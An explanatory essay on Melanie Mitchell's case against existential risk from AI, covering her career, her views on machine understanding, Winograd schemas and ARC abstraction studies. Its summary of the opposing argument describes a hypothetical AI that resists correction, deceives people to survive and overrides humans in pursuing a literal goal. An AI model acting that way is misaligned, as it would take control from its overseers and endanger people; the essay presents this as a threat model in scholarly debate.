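# Melanie Mitchell's case against existential risk from AI

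## Who Melanie Mitchell is and what she claims

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico for the study of complex systems, such as ant colonies, brains and societies, in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that no single part controls. She studies how people and machines form abstractions and draw analogies. She is also a prominent opponent of the view that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential threat, meaning something that could end human civilisation or damage it beyond recovery. She does not call such a threat impossible. She holds that the evidence gives no good reason to expect one in the foreseeable future. (Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher, is a different person.)

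### Career

Mitchell majored in mathematics and was teaching it in a high school when she came across *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter about how intelligence could arise from something like a brain. She gave this account in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of x* (2021), but in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) she said she found the book in college. She chose her career because of it, pursued Hofstadter as an adviser, joined his group, and worked with him on Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles. She received her doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1990, during one of the "AI winters" when the field lost funding and confidence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Concepts, Analogies, Common Sense & Future of AI*, she recalled being advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her CV.

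Mitchell also studies complex systems. She was one of the first resident faculty at the Santa Fe Institute and pioneered its programme in adaptive computation, according to the institute's *New book* (2019). In one project, she and Jim Crutchfield used simulated evolution to breed rules for cellular automata, grids of simple cells that each update based on the states of their neighbours. Once the rules had become good at a hard computing problem, Mitchell and Crutchfield analysed how they worked. Her website also lists posts at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Oregon Graduate Institute and Portland State University. She is now the James B. Alley Jr. Professor at Santa Fe.

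In her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Mitchell explains computer vision, game-playing programs and machine translation to general readers. She gives many examples of machines that fail to understand what they process, and warns against trusting automated systems more than they deserve.

### Hofstadter at Google

The book opens at a May 2014 meeting at Google, where Hofstadter told about twenty engineers that he was terrified. Several of them said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn them into AI.

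He began with chess. In 1979 he had speculated that no program would beat every human player unless it had general intelligence, in which case it would do much more than play chess. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, and it could do nothing else. Hofstadter admitted to the room that he had been "dead wrong". Music troubled him more. A program called EMI had composed mazurkas in the style of Chopin, and when a pianist at the Eastman School of Music played one alongside a little-known mazurka by Chopin, many of the theory and composition faculty picked the machine's piece as the real one. Mitchell later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that machine-made beauty of that kind was "really the line for him".

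Hofstadter had never doubted that a machine could think in principle, since a brain is matter that obeys physical law, but he had counted on it being very hard to build one. He feared that human thought would prove easy to mechanise, so that the things he valued most in people would turn out to be a "bag of tricks". Publishers Weekly's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book, highlights the same fear, that a "superficial set of brute-force algorithms could explain the human spirit". He also talked about machines overtaking people and leaving them as "relics", an idea he had met in the work of Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts a "Singularity" in which self-improving AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Hofstadter doubted the forecast but could not quite dismiss it. In Mitchell's telling, though, his terror came from the thought that the mind might be easy to mechanise.

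The engineers were mystified. Several expected human-level AI within thirty years and did not fear it. Mitchell had assumed that AI would not reach that level within a century, and hearing people she respected talk this way made her wonder whether she had underestimated the field.

Hofstadter feared that simple machines would match the mind, whereas Mitchell fears that people will wrongly believe they have. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), an essay first published in The New York Times in November 2018, she wrote that the main danger of AI systems is that we will "trust them too much and give them too ...". She ended the discussion with the AI researcher Pedro Domingos's remark that the trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world. When the podcast host Jeremie Harris asked for her most serious concerns in the interview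 *Existential risk from AI* (Harris, 2021), she listed fake media and disinformation, racial and gender bias, surveillance, and autonomous weapons whose promoters are too confident that they can prove them reliable.

Mitchell said in a 2022 podcast interview that the Singularity left her unconvinced because Kurzweil extrapolated from the exponential growth of computer hardware, while knowledge of how intelligence works was not growing exponentially. She dislikes the label "AI skeptic" because she works in AI. She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that she expects people to build intelligent machines eventually, though perhaps not of the present kind.

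### The argument she is answering

The worry that machines might take control is old. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it the likely outcome. The versions that Mitchell answers come mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* appeared in the same year as hers. In outline:

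1. People may build a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom's definition, as Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, quotes it, requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", social skills and general wisdom included.
2. Great intelligence would not by itself give the machine good aims. This is the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.
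3. Whatever its final goal, the machine would have reason to adopt certain instrumental goals, which are goals useful for reaching many other goals. Staying in operation is the standard example.
4. If its final goal departed from what people want, it would therefore resist correction, and because it was the more capable party it would win. Humans would lose control, perhaps permanently.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained the third step in one of four interviews that Griffiths (2023) recorded before the Munk Debate. In that public debate in Toronto, Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio said that a system has to survive long enough to achieve its goal, and that it needs some control over its surroundings to be sure of surviving. Those surroundings include people, so the system may find it useful to please or fool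 them. He added that engineers find it very hard to write down exactly what they intend, so the stated goal is likely to differ somewhat from the intended one from the start. Closing that gap, so that an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend, is the problem of alignment.

None of this requires the machine to hate anyone. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Tegmark, in his interview with Griffiths, compares this to the way people drove species to extinction as a by-product of cutting down rainforest for money.

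Two further claims make the argument urgent. The first is that a machine that reached general human intelligence could read everything ever written and use its abilities to improve itself, so it might soon become superintelligent. The second is that even a small probability of such a machine in the foreseeable future would justify preparing now, given what is at stake. Mitchell includes both claims in her summary of the case made by people she teasingly calls the "superintelligentsia."

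### Her case, reconstructed

Mitchell's reply is spread across essays, interviews and a debate. The numbered version below reconstructs it from several texts from 2018 to 2026, using her premises but adding their order and the connections between them.

1. Present AI systems lack humanlike understanding.
2. Their recent gains do not show otherwise.
3. A machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would not blindly pursue a harmful literal goal.
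4. Present systems have no goals of their own.
5. Society's layers of protection limit what people can do by misusing AI.

So the evidence does not support an existential threat in the foreseeable future.

The claim about understanding is the oldest. Mitchell uses "understanding" to mean having concepts and models of the world that support explanation, prediction and use in new situations. In 2018 she wrote that the AI systems of the time "sorely lack the essence of human intelligence", and she doubted that larger networks and more data would supply it. She called this obstacle the "barrier of meaning", a phrase she borrowed from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. The claim challenges the first step of the standard argument, because a machine that does not understand the situations it deals with is a long way from exceeding humans in nearly everything. Shane Legg of Google's DeepMind had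 predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, and Mitchell was "certain" that this forecast and others like it would fall short. A year later she wrote that generally intelligent AI was "many decades, if not centuries" away.

Her second premise is that success on a task does not show what abilities produced it. A student who has memorised a textbook solution can reproduce it and still fail on a slightly altered problem, which psychologists call performance without competence. This premise is her answer to the obvious objection that AI systems have since become far better. In 2021 she told Harris that she was surprised by the fluency of GPT-3, a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text), but she attributed it to statistical association and did not believe that a larger version would become generally intelligent. By 2026 she was much more surprised, and told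 Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could take AI as far as it has come. She was willing to call it creative when a model solved an old mathematical problem by joining two branches of mathematics.

*Jagged Intelligence* (2026), her essay for The Yale Review, describes the same unevenness in AI tools, which excel at some problems and fail surprisingly at others much like them. Its alarming subtitle, "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs", may misrepresent her position. In her newsletter post *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*, she explained that the journal came up with the title and that she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence". Her wording has loosened over time. In 2018 she wrote that AI programs do not understand their inputs or outputs "in any humanlike way". In 2026 she told Quanta Magazine that there may be no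 single notion of real understanding, and that a model can understand a task along one dimension but not another. That conversation was about how to test machine cognition, and she did not restate her view of existential risk in it.

Unlike the premises next to it, the third is about machines that do not exist yet. Mitchell argued in 2019 that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be separated from the ability to reason. She thought the same would be true of a generally intelligent machine. Its goals would develop along with the rest of its intelligence as it lived among people, and common sense and social judgment would temper how it pursued them. She granted that she could not prove this. Her view directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which she rejected in 2021, telling Harris, "I just don't believe that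 at all." A superintelligent machine that killed everyone to cut emissions seemed to her a contradiction, because it would lack something that intelligence includes.

In 2023 Mitchell told Griffiths that existing AI systems "don't want anything." She described them as tools with no agency of their own, where agency means having goals and acting on one's own initiative to reach them. If she is right, present AI has no final goals from which instrumental goals could follow. She said people see intentions in these systems because we tend to project goals onto anything that talks to us in fluent language.

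The four-step argument does not address people who use AI to do harm on purpose, since a perfectly obedient machine could serve a murderous owner. Mitchell told Griffiths that this "bad actor" scenario was the only plausible one. Her answer draws on her work on complex systems, which can be resilient as well as fragile. An attack would have to get through layers of institutions and technologies, and she did not believe that AI would give anyone a new and uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity. She expected AI to magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps to disrupt economies, harms she ranks below existential ones. She also rejected the suggestion that people might hand over one decision after another until machines ran everything, because she thought AI would not become capable or autonomous enough for that in the near future.

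Mitchell's conclusion does not extend to the distant future. She told Griffiths that she could not possibly say what AI will be like 500 years from now. When Harris asked her two years earlier about a superintelligence that people had raised badly, she called it possible and "a very distant kind of risk".

Mitchell has emphasized different premises over the years. In 2018 and 2019 she relied mainly on the lack of understanding (1) and on the claim that real intelligence brings common sense with it (3). In 2023 she emphasized the absence of goals (4) and the resilience of society (5), although in 2021 she had answered "No" when Harris asked whether society would adapt to AI in time. By 2026 she relied mostly on the claim that impressive performance does not establish humanlike understanding (2).

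## What she means by understanding and common sense

Mitchell's first two premises depend on the word "understanding", which she has never strictly defined. She describes human understanding as consisting of concepts and mental models that people can use in new situations. People build these models from common sense, their mostly unspoken knowledge of objects, people and causes.

### The barrier of meaning

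In her 2018 essay on the "barrier of meaning", Mitchell based her argument on the mistakes that AI programs make. Her phone transcribed "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as "The bear headed man needed a hat". Google Translate turned "I put the pig in the pen" into a French sentence in which the pig goes into a writing pen. People get such sentences right without noticing any ambiguity, because they know what hats are for and how big pigs are. When researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner of a picture of a living room, vision programs began to misidentify other things in the room.

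Her clearest example is a program that learned the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall. It learned entirely from the pixels on the screen and played better than people do. Mitchell told the physicist Sean Carroll in an interview that when another group moved the paddle up by two pixels, the program could no longer play. She said this was because it "hadn't abstracted the notion of a paddle as an object". The blog post *AI can't do common sense* (2019) quotes the interview at length.

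The kind of mistake matters, since mistakes alone would prove little when optical illusions fool people too. A player who knew what a paddle was would adjust after a moment and carry on, so the collapse in the program's performance is good evidence that it had only learned which move goes with which pattern of pixels. It is not evidence about other programs, though, and every example in the 2018 essay predates GPT-3 and its successors.

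### What understanding consists of

In October 2018, a month before the essay appeared, thirty researchers, including psychologists, philosophers and specialists in animal behaviour, met at the Santa Fe Institute to discuss what understanding is. Mitchell was one of the organisers. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) reports that the group listed "correlates" of understanding, features that accompany it in people and other animals, rather than proposing a definition. Together with her other work, the list shows how she thinks understanding builds up.

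It starts with core knowledge, which people are born with or acquire very early. This includes an intuitive physics of how objects behave and affect each other, and an intuitive psychology of what other people have in mind and why they communicate. It also includes ideas so basic that adults rarely think of them as knowledge, such as the idea that the world contains separate objects or that events have causes. Researchers still disagree about how far human concepts are innate, as Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) point out in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. (David Krakauer is her colleague at Santa Fe, and their survey appeared in PNAS in 2023.) Her argument does not depend on the answer, as long as people have this knowledge and machines lack it.

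Common sense is core knowledge applied to ordinary life, together with everything people learn by living in the world. Mitchell illustrated it with driving in an Aeon essay quoted in Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (2019). A driver goes over a torn paper bag in the road but swerves around broken glass. She stops for a dog but keeps going towards a flock of pigeons, because pigeons fly away. She might drive through a pile of snow but steer around a snowman, because she sees that somebody took trouble to make it and that this matters, even though she never learned a rule about snowmen.

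People use such knowledge to build mental models, which they can run forward like a simulation. Mitchell (2023) wrote in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, an essay for *Science*, that these models reflect the causes of events and not merely correlations among them. The difference matters when somebody intervenes. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, but pushing its needle back up will not keep the rain away, and someone who understands the causes knows this without trying it. The driver who keeps going towards the pigeons has run her model a few seconds into the future. She can also use it to work out what would have happened if she had not stopped the car in time.

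Understanding, in Mitchell's sense, requires more than good prediction. She and Krakauer compare the growth of human understanding to the history of astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the movements of the planets with a complicated arrangement of circles upon circles. Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with gravity. The models became more compact, and Newton's supplied a cause. Mitchell and Krakauer think that people understand everyday things the same way, from little data and with simple models that make causes clear. A large language model, by contrast, has billions of parameters and learns how words go together from enormous collections of text.

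Mental models are made up of concepts. One workshop participant suggested that a machine that has the concept of jumping should be able to jump when told to, point to someone else who is jumping, and act out a jump with two fingers. It should also jump without hitting the ceiling, and jump gently when people are near. Dictionary definitions of jumping don't mention the ceiling, but anyone who has the concept takes it into account. Mitchell's slides for a 2019 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning*, illustrate the concept of "walking a dog" with photographs that range from an ordinary walk to somebody walking a dog from a car.

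Seeing the person in the car as a dog walker takes an analogy, because much of what usually goes with the concept is missing but the relation between person and dog is the same. Analogy lets people apply a concept to a new situation. Mitchell thinks machines will need to make good analogies before they can approach humanlike intelligence, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*. In the 2019 slides she said the most important open problem in AI was forming concepts and using them fluidly. Her research group has since built tests of that ability.

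### Consciousness, meaning and competence

Understanding in this sense differs from consciousness, which means having experiences. A machine could in principle have an accurate causal model of kitchens, and cook in one it had never seen, without feeling anything. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* treats the two questions separately, discussing whether a language model could be conscious and referring readers to other work on whether a machine understands text.

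One example that Mitchell and Krakauer discuss ties understanding to sensation. People know what "tickle" means because they have bodies and have felt one, whereas a language model can only connect the word to other words. If understanding a tickle requires the sensation, nothing without sensations can understand it. Mitchell and Krakauer present this as an argument from one side of the debate. Mitchell's usual examples do not depend on sensation, since a driver needs no particular feeling to know that pigeons fly.

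The linguist Emily Bender makes a stronger claim than Mitchell. She and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can learn the form of language but not its meaning. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes them as "completely dismissive" of the idea that language models understand anything. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether talk of understanding is a category error here, as Bender's view implies. They also ask whether the models might form humanlike concepts from text, or whether correlations on a huge scale could do the same job as concepts. Mitchell's diagnosis also covers more machines than Bender's, because it applies to systems that recognise faces or play games without handling language.

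The philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" describes abilities that require no grasp of the reasons behind them. Termites build elaborate mounds without a plan, and a calculator adds without knowing what numbers are. Dennett thought comprehension grows by degrees out of such competences, so he would not expect a single barrier between them. Mitchell and Krakauer use the phrase, without mentioning him, when they ask whether it fits language models or whether the models have "a new, nonhuman form of understanding".

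Dennett's phrase fits the Breakout program, which could play the standard game, but a program that scores well on a test by using a shortcut lacks even the competence. A shortcut is a surface pattern that gives right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. Mitchell and Krakauer's example is BERT, an early language model that came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. In one item, somebody argues that felons should be allowed to vote, because stealing a car at 17 should not cost a person full citizenship for life. The test-taker then chooses which statement fits the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. Researchers found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

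### The burned hamburger

In her 2019 book, Mitchell tells a story about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned, he complains loudly, and he storms out without paying. Most readers confidently answer no when asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't say. They know that people dislike burned food, that customers normally pay for what they eat, and that a man who storms out probably hasn't finished his meal.

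She used the story again to examine machine translation, which some technology companies claimed had reached human level. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the programs distorted the story because they mishandled its idioms, its tone and what it left unstated. When an idiom has no equivalent, a human translator can picture the scene and describe it in other words, which a program with no model of the scene cannot do.

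The story is an illustration, not a scored test. Chatbots now answer questions of this kind easily, but their success on this one is hard to interpret because the story and its answer have been in print for years and may be in the training data. A new twist would be more informative. If the man came back the next day, ashamed, to pay for his dinner, readers would start to wonder whether he had eaten the hamburger after all.

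### Winograd schemas

Winograd schemas test something similar in a form that is easy to score. Each is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or so, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The original example came from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, and *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the test's web page, gives it as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" are the councilmen. Replace "feared" with "advocated", and "they" are the demonstrators. The grammar is the same both times, so the reader has to know something about councils and demonstrations. Hector Levesque proposed collecting such pairs as a challenge like the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

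Mitchell discusses other examples in *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021). In one pair of sentences, somebody pours water from a bottle into a cup "until it was full" or "until it was empty". To tell that "it" means the cup in the first sentence and the bottle in the second, a reader has to follow the water from one container to the other. The test's designers believed that nobody could find the answers with a search engine, though a program that guesses gets half of them right.

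The winning program in a 2016 competition scored 58%. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni joked that it is hard to believe AI will take over the world when it cannot tell what "it" refers to. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got nearly 90% on a benchmark set of schemas. By December 2021 language models had reached about 97% on the schemas in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, which is about what people score. Machines had passed the test roughly two years after Mitchell used it in her book to illustrate how far they were from common sense.

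She did not accept that they now understood. Many of the schemas, she replied, allowed shortcuts. In one, a sports car passes a mail truck "because it was going faster" or "because it was going slower". English text tends to associate sports cars with speed and mail trucks with slowness, and a program that has absorbed these associations gets both sentences right without knowing what it is for one vehicle to pass another. (If the mail truck passed the sports car, the same associations would give the wrong answer both times.)

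Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had already tried to remove such shortcuts. In 2019 they created WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 sentences. They paid online workers to write sentence pairs and then discarded any sentence that a fairly simple AI method could solve too easily. Models that had matched people on the original schemas did much worse on WinoGrande. Larger models then improved, and by late 2021 the best got close to 90%, compared with about 94% for people.

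Mitchell still thought it "not likely" that the models had humanlike common sense. The simple method might have missed shortcuts that a huge network could find. It had also checked sentences one at a time, which left some without their twins. In a follow-up study, researchers kept only the complete pairs and required a right answer to both sentences, and the models were then much less accurate than people. This correction is sensible because a program that ignores the changed word and gives the same answer both times gets half of the single sentences right but none of the pairs.

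The evidence for her diagnosis is uneven. When researchers removed the cue they suspected BERT was using, its score collapsed. The result for WinoGrande pairs shows that the models were less reliable than the 90% score suggested, but a less reliable system may still have some understanding. In the sports car example, Mitchell showed that a shortcut was available, but nobody had shown that the models used it. She also acknowledged that WinoGrande scores rose almost entirely because of bigger networks and more training data, which in 2018 she had thought unlikely to break the barrier.

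### What text leaves out

More fundamentally, Mitchell argued in the 2021 essay for Quanta Magazine that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that a machine exposed only to language "cannot gain such an understanding". People writing for other people rarely state what everyone knows, such as that vehicles are objects or that their drivers have their own agendas. The most basic knowledge is therefore the least likely to appear in a language model's training text. She proposed that researchers first give machines what she called "infant metaphysics", a baby's grasp of things like space and time, and test for that before anything more advanced.

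The workshop's list also includes the body. According to the embodied-cognition hypothesis, understanding arises from a brain and a body interacting with the world, and a brain alone would not be enough. As evidence, Mitchell cites a finding that children begin to understand other people's goals only once they can reach for objects themselves. Everyday language also suggests a link to the body, since people speak of greeting someone "warmly" or giving them "the cold shoulder". Social life matters too, because people learn much of what they know about one another by interacting.

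Mitchell said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that she does not think cognition and perception are separate, though people like to separate them. If she is right, a system trained only on text lacks part of cognition. But in her 2019 slides she claims only that humanlike concepts "may require" a body and a humanlike childhood, and her workshop report calls the evidence for embodiment controversial. The report also notes that a body would not be sufficient, since robot vacuum cleaners have one.

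*Language writ large* agrees that language models have no sensorimotor grounding, meaning that they cannot connect words to things through the senses and movement. But it suggests that language itself, at a large enough scale, has constraints that account for some of the models' apparent coherence and depth. This is plausible, because writers live in a world of objects and causes, and their writing follows its patterns even where they don't spell them out. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* is less optimistic. It points out that some knowledge, such as how to drive a car, is hard to put into words, and it assumes that models combining text with other kinds of input have only a shallow understanding so far. When a 2022 survey asked specialists whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, 51%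 of the 480 who answered said it could.

Mitchell's argument shows that text is a poor source for some kinds of knowledge, but not that a machine could never work that knowledge out from indirect traces. The "cannot" of 2021 was therefore stronger than her argument supported. A year later, she and Krakauer treated the question as undecided in their survey. The argument is more convincing for skills such as driving, where even people learn little from a written description.

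### The charge of shifting standards

Critics object that understanding is too loosely defined for claims about it to be tested. *Understanding Understanding* points out that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor explain how to evaluate it, and proposes a framework in which researchers choose the questions, answers and explanations that matter for a given purpose. *The Singleton Fallacy* argues that critics of language models wrongly treat understanding as one uniform thing, and that a grasp of the structure of language might well be one kind of understanding among several. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, call the dispute between "genuine understanding" and "pattern matching" an impasse. They would rather study whatever form of understanding the models build from text,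 on its own terms.

Mitchell concedes in her workshop report that understanding is "ill-defined". She cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's name for such terms, "suitcase words", because people pack so many meanings into them. But she argues that science often relies on concepts that nobody has fully defined, such as "gene" and "force". The comparison only partly supports her, because biologists could count inherited traits long before they knew what a gene was, and physicists have agreed ways to measure a force. The two sides in the argument about machine understanding have no measure that both accept.

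A related complaint is that the standard rises whenever a machine meets it. People once thought, as Hofstadter did, that chess required general intelligence, and later that Winograd schemas required common sense. In both cases they changed their minds after a program succeeded. Mitchell acknowledged this pattern on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that once a machine can do a task, people look back and decide that this was not what they wanted to call intelligence. She thinks people may keep refining the idea this way until they work out what they mean by it.

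Her main reply is her second premise, that passing a test is different from having the ability it is meant to measure. A high score is evidence of an ability only if there is no easier way to get the score. People have few easier ways, because nobody can memorise the statistics of billions of sentences, so someone who gets the pronouns right has probably pictured the scene. A language model can store such statistics, so the same score is weaker evidence of the ability in a model than in a person. Replacing a test after finding a shortcut in it is therefore not suspicious.

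This refutes the argument that a high score by itself proves humanlike understanding, and BERT's collapse alone would be enough. It gives weaker support to Mitchell's own premise that the machines lack understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer write that many undetected shortcuts probably exist, and that for the largest models every test may contain correlations that permit near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. If so, every failure would support the premise, but no success could count against it. To avoid this, a critic has to say in advance which change to the test should make a system without understanding fail, and then accept the result. The altered version of BERT's test and scoring by pairs both meet that condition, but suspecting a shortcut that nobody has found does not.

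Mitchell and Krakauer acknowledge part of the difficulty when they ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding. They mention AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, as systems that may have an "alien" kind of intuition. A machine could therefore outperform people without humanlike understanding, which makes the premise easier to defend but less reassuring about existential risk.

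*The Singleton Fallacy* places the burden of proof on those who deny that language models understand. It seems fairer to let the burden depend on what someone is trying to show. A company that asks people to trust its program with driving should show that the program understands roads, and Mitchell's doubts about tests are a good reason to demand more than a benchmark score. When she argues against existential risk, the burden is hers, because she offers the lack of understanding as a reason not to expect a catastrophe. Doubts about the tests cannot establish that lack, because they only make it uncertain whether a high-scoring system understands.

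## How her group tests abstraction

Mitchell's research group at the Santa Fe Institute builds tests that a system relying on shortcuts should fail. Its main tests are coloured-grid puzzles that require no language and very little knowledge of the world. They test abstraction, the ability to see a general pattern in particular cases and apply it to new ones.

### Coloured grids

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle, or task, starts with a few pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and an answer counts only if every square is right.

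A simple example, modelled on a task from Mitchell's group, uses grids with a single row. In the first pair, the row red, red, blue, red, red becomes one blue square. In the second, blue, red, green becomes one red square. The new grid is yellow, blue, green. Most people would answer blue, because the rule seems to be "keep the colour in the middle". The grids in real tasks can have up to 30 rows and columns and use ten colours. The rule in a real task might be to extend a line diagonally until it hits the edge, or to count objects and keep the most common kind.

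Chollet wanted the tasks to require only core knowledge about objects, small numbers and simple shapes. But many rules fit any few examples, so the solver has to find the simple one that a person would see.

Programs did badly at first. The program that won a 2020 competition solved 21% of 100 hidden tasks by searching through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations until one combination reproduced the examples. Its creator wrote that he did not feel it "brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

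### Sixteen concepts

A solver that can't count may still get a counting task right, because another strategy may happen to work on that one grid. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, tried to address this by writing ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each of the 160 tasks has three test grids, for a total of 480. They kept the tasks easier than Chollet's, because a test that is too hard for every machine can hide progress.

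The tasks for sameness vary widely. In one, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that point in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they are not. A trick that works for one of these will probably fail on the others, so a solver that gets nearly all of the sameness tasks right probably has the concept. The same number of correct answers spread across unrelated tasks would be weaker evidence, because the solver could have used a different narrow trick for each. Moskvichev and colleagues admit that a few of their tasks have shortcuts, and they rely on the variety within each group to keep any program from solving most of a group that way.

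The study's scores date from 2023 and are now out of date. Its 415 human participants got 91% of the test grids right on average, and at least 83% for every concept. The winner of the 2020 competition averaged 51% and the runner-up 28%. OpenAI's GPT-4, which received the grids as rows of digits, averaged 19% and got at most 33% on any concept. The people and the programs all had three guesses per grid. People's mistakes were often near misses. For example, one person copied an object to the right place but deleted the original, while the winning program did not seem to have a concept of copying at all.

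Moskvichev and colleagues called ARC "a wide-open challenge for AI" and doubted that larger versions of the winning search methods would get close to human performance. After a 2024 competition in which the best entry got about 54%, Chollet and his colleagues tested a different kind of system, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. It is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 76% at a low-effort setting and 88% at a high-effort one. People average 64% on a somewhat easier set.

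### Right answers from the wrong rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell, tested whether o3 and its rivals solved the puzzles using the same patterns people see. They gave all 480 ConceptARC test grids to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one guess per grid and had to state its rule in words. In some runs the grids came as text, with a digit for each colour, which is the usual format for ARC. In others they came as images. The researchers also varied how long the models could reason and whether they could write and run Python code.

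Members of the team then read and sorted the rules. An "intended" rule captured the concept the task was about. An "unintended" rule fitted the examples without capturing the concept, and a wrong rule did not fit the examples. The team also sorted rules that people had written during the 2023 study in the same way. The percentages below are for medium reasoning effort with Python available.

| Solver and format | Correct answers | Of these, with an unintended rule | Of these, with a wrong rule |
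|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The score for people is lower than in 2023 because it counts only the first guess. With text input, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with about 9% for people.

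Claude's rule for a "middle colour" task is an example of an unintended rule. It took the values that occur least often, sorted them by size, and chose the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. In the standard code, blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3 and yellow is 4. These digits are arbitrary labels, so their order has nothing to do with the puzzle. In the tiny example above, the rule correctly gives blue for the first pair and red for the second, but it gives green for the new row of yellow, blue and green. In the real task, the rule happened to produce the right grid, so it would have counted as a success in the score.

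Some shortcuts are harder to catch. In one task, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the one below. This rule would have given the right answer on the task's other test grids too. It would fail if the bottom shape were solid and mostly uncovered while a thin, spidery shape lay on top. Across the text runs, about 71% of the rules that fitted the examples in this concept group were unintended.

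The true gap between people and the models could be smaller than the table suggests. The team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, mostly because the rules were unclear or missing, and the 9% figure for people leaves them out. If all of them had been unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw images, while the models that did well saw digits, and anyone who looks at rows of digits may start to notice which ones are bigger. Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested this, and that they are disputing the inference from high scores on the text version to humanlike abstraction. The reply is fair, but the study still cannot separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of reading digits.

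A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. The team found that the rules matched the models' own grids in over 90% of cases, which makes them reasonable evidence but doesn't show what happened inside the network. The rules also varied when the researchers ran a sample of 48 grids three times. A model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases.

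A small follow-up experiment avoids most of these problems. The team replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Someone who had found the intended rule would barely notice the change. In two runs on ARC's public evaluation set, GPT-5.2's scores dropped from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, its score dropped from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. Strings of punctuation may also just be harder for a language model to read, so shortcuts need not account for the whole drop. GPT-5.2 also kept most of its ability, at least on the original ARC, whereas BERT's score fell to about chance once researchers removed the cue it relied on.

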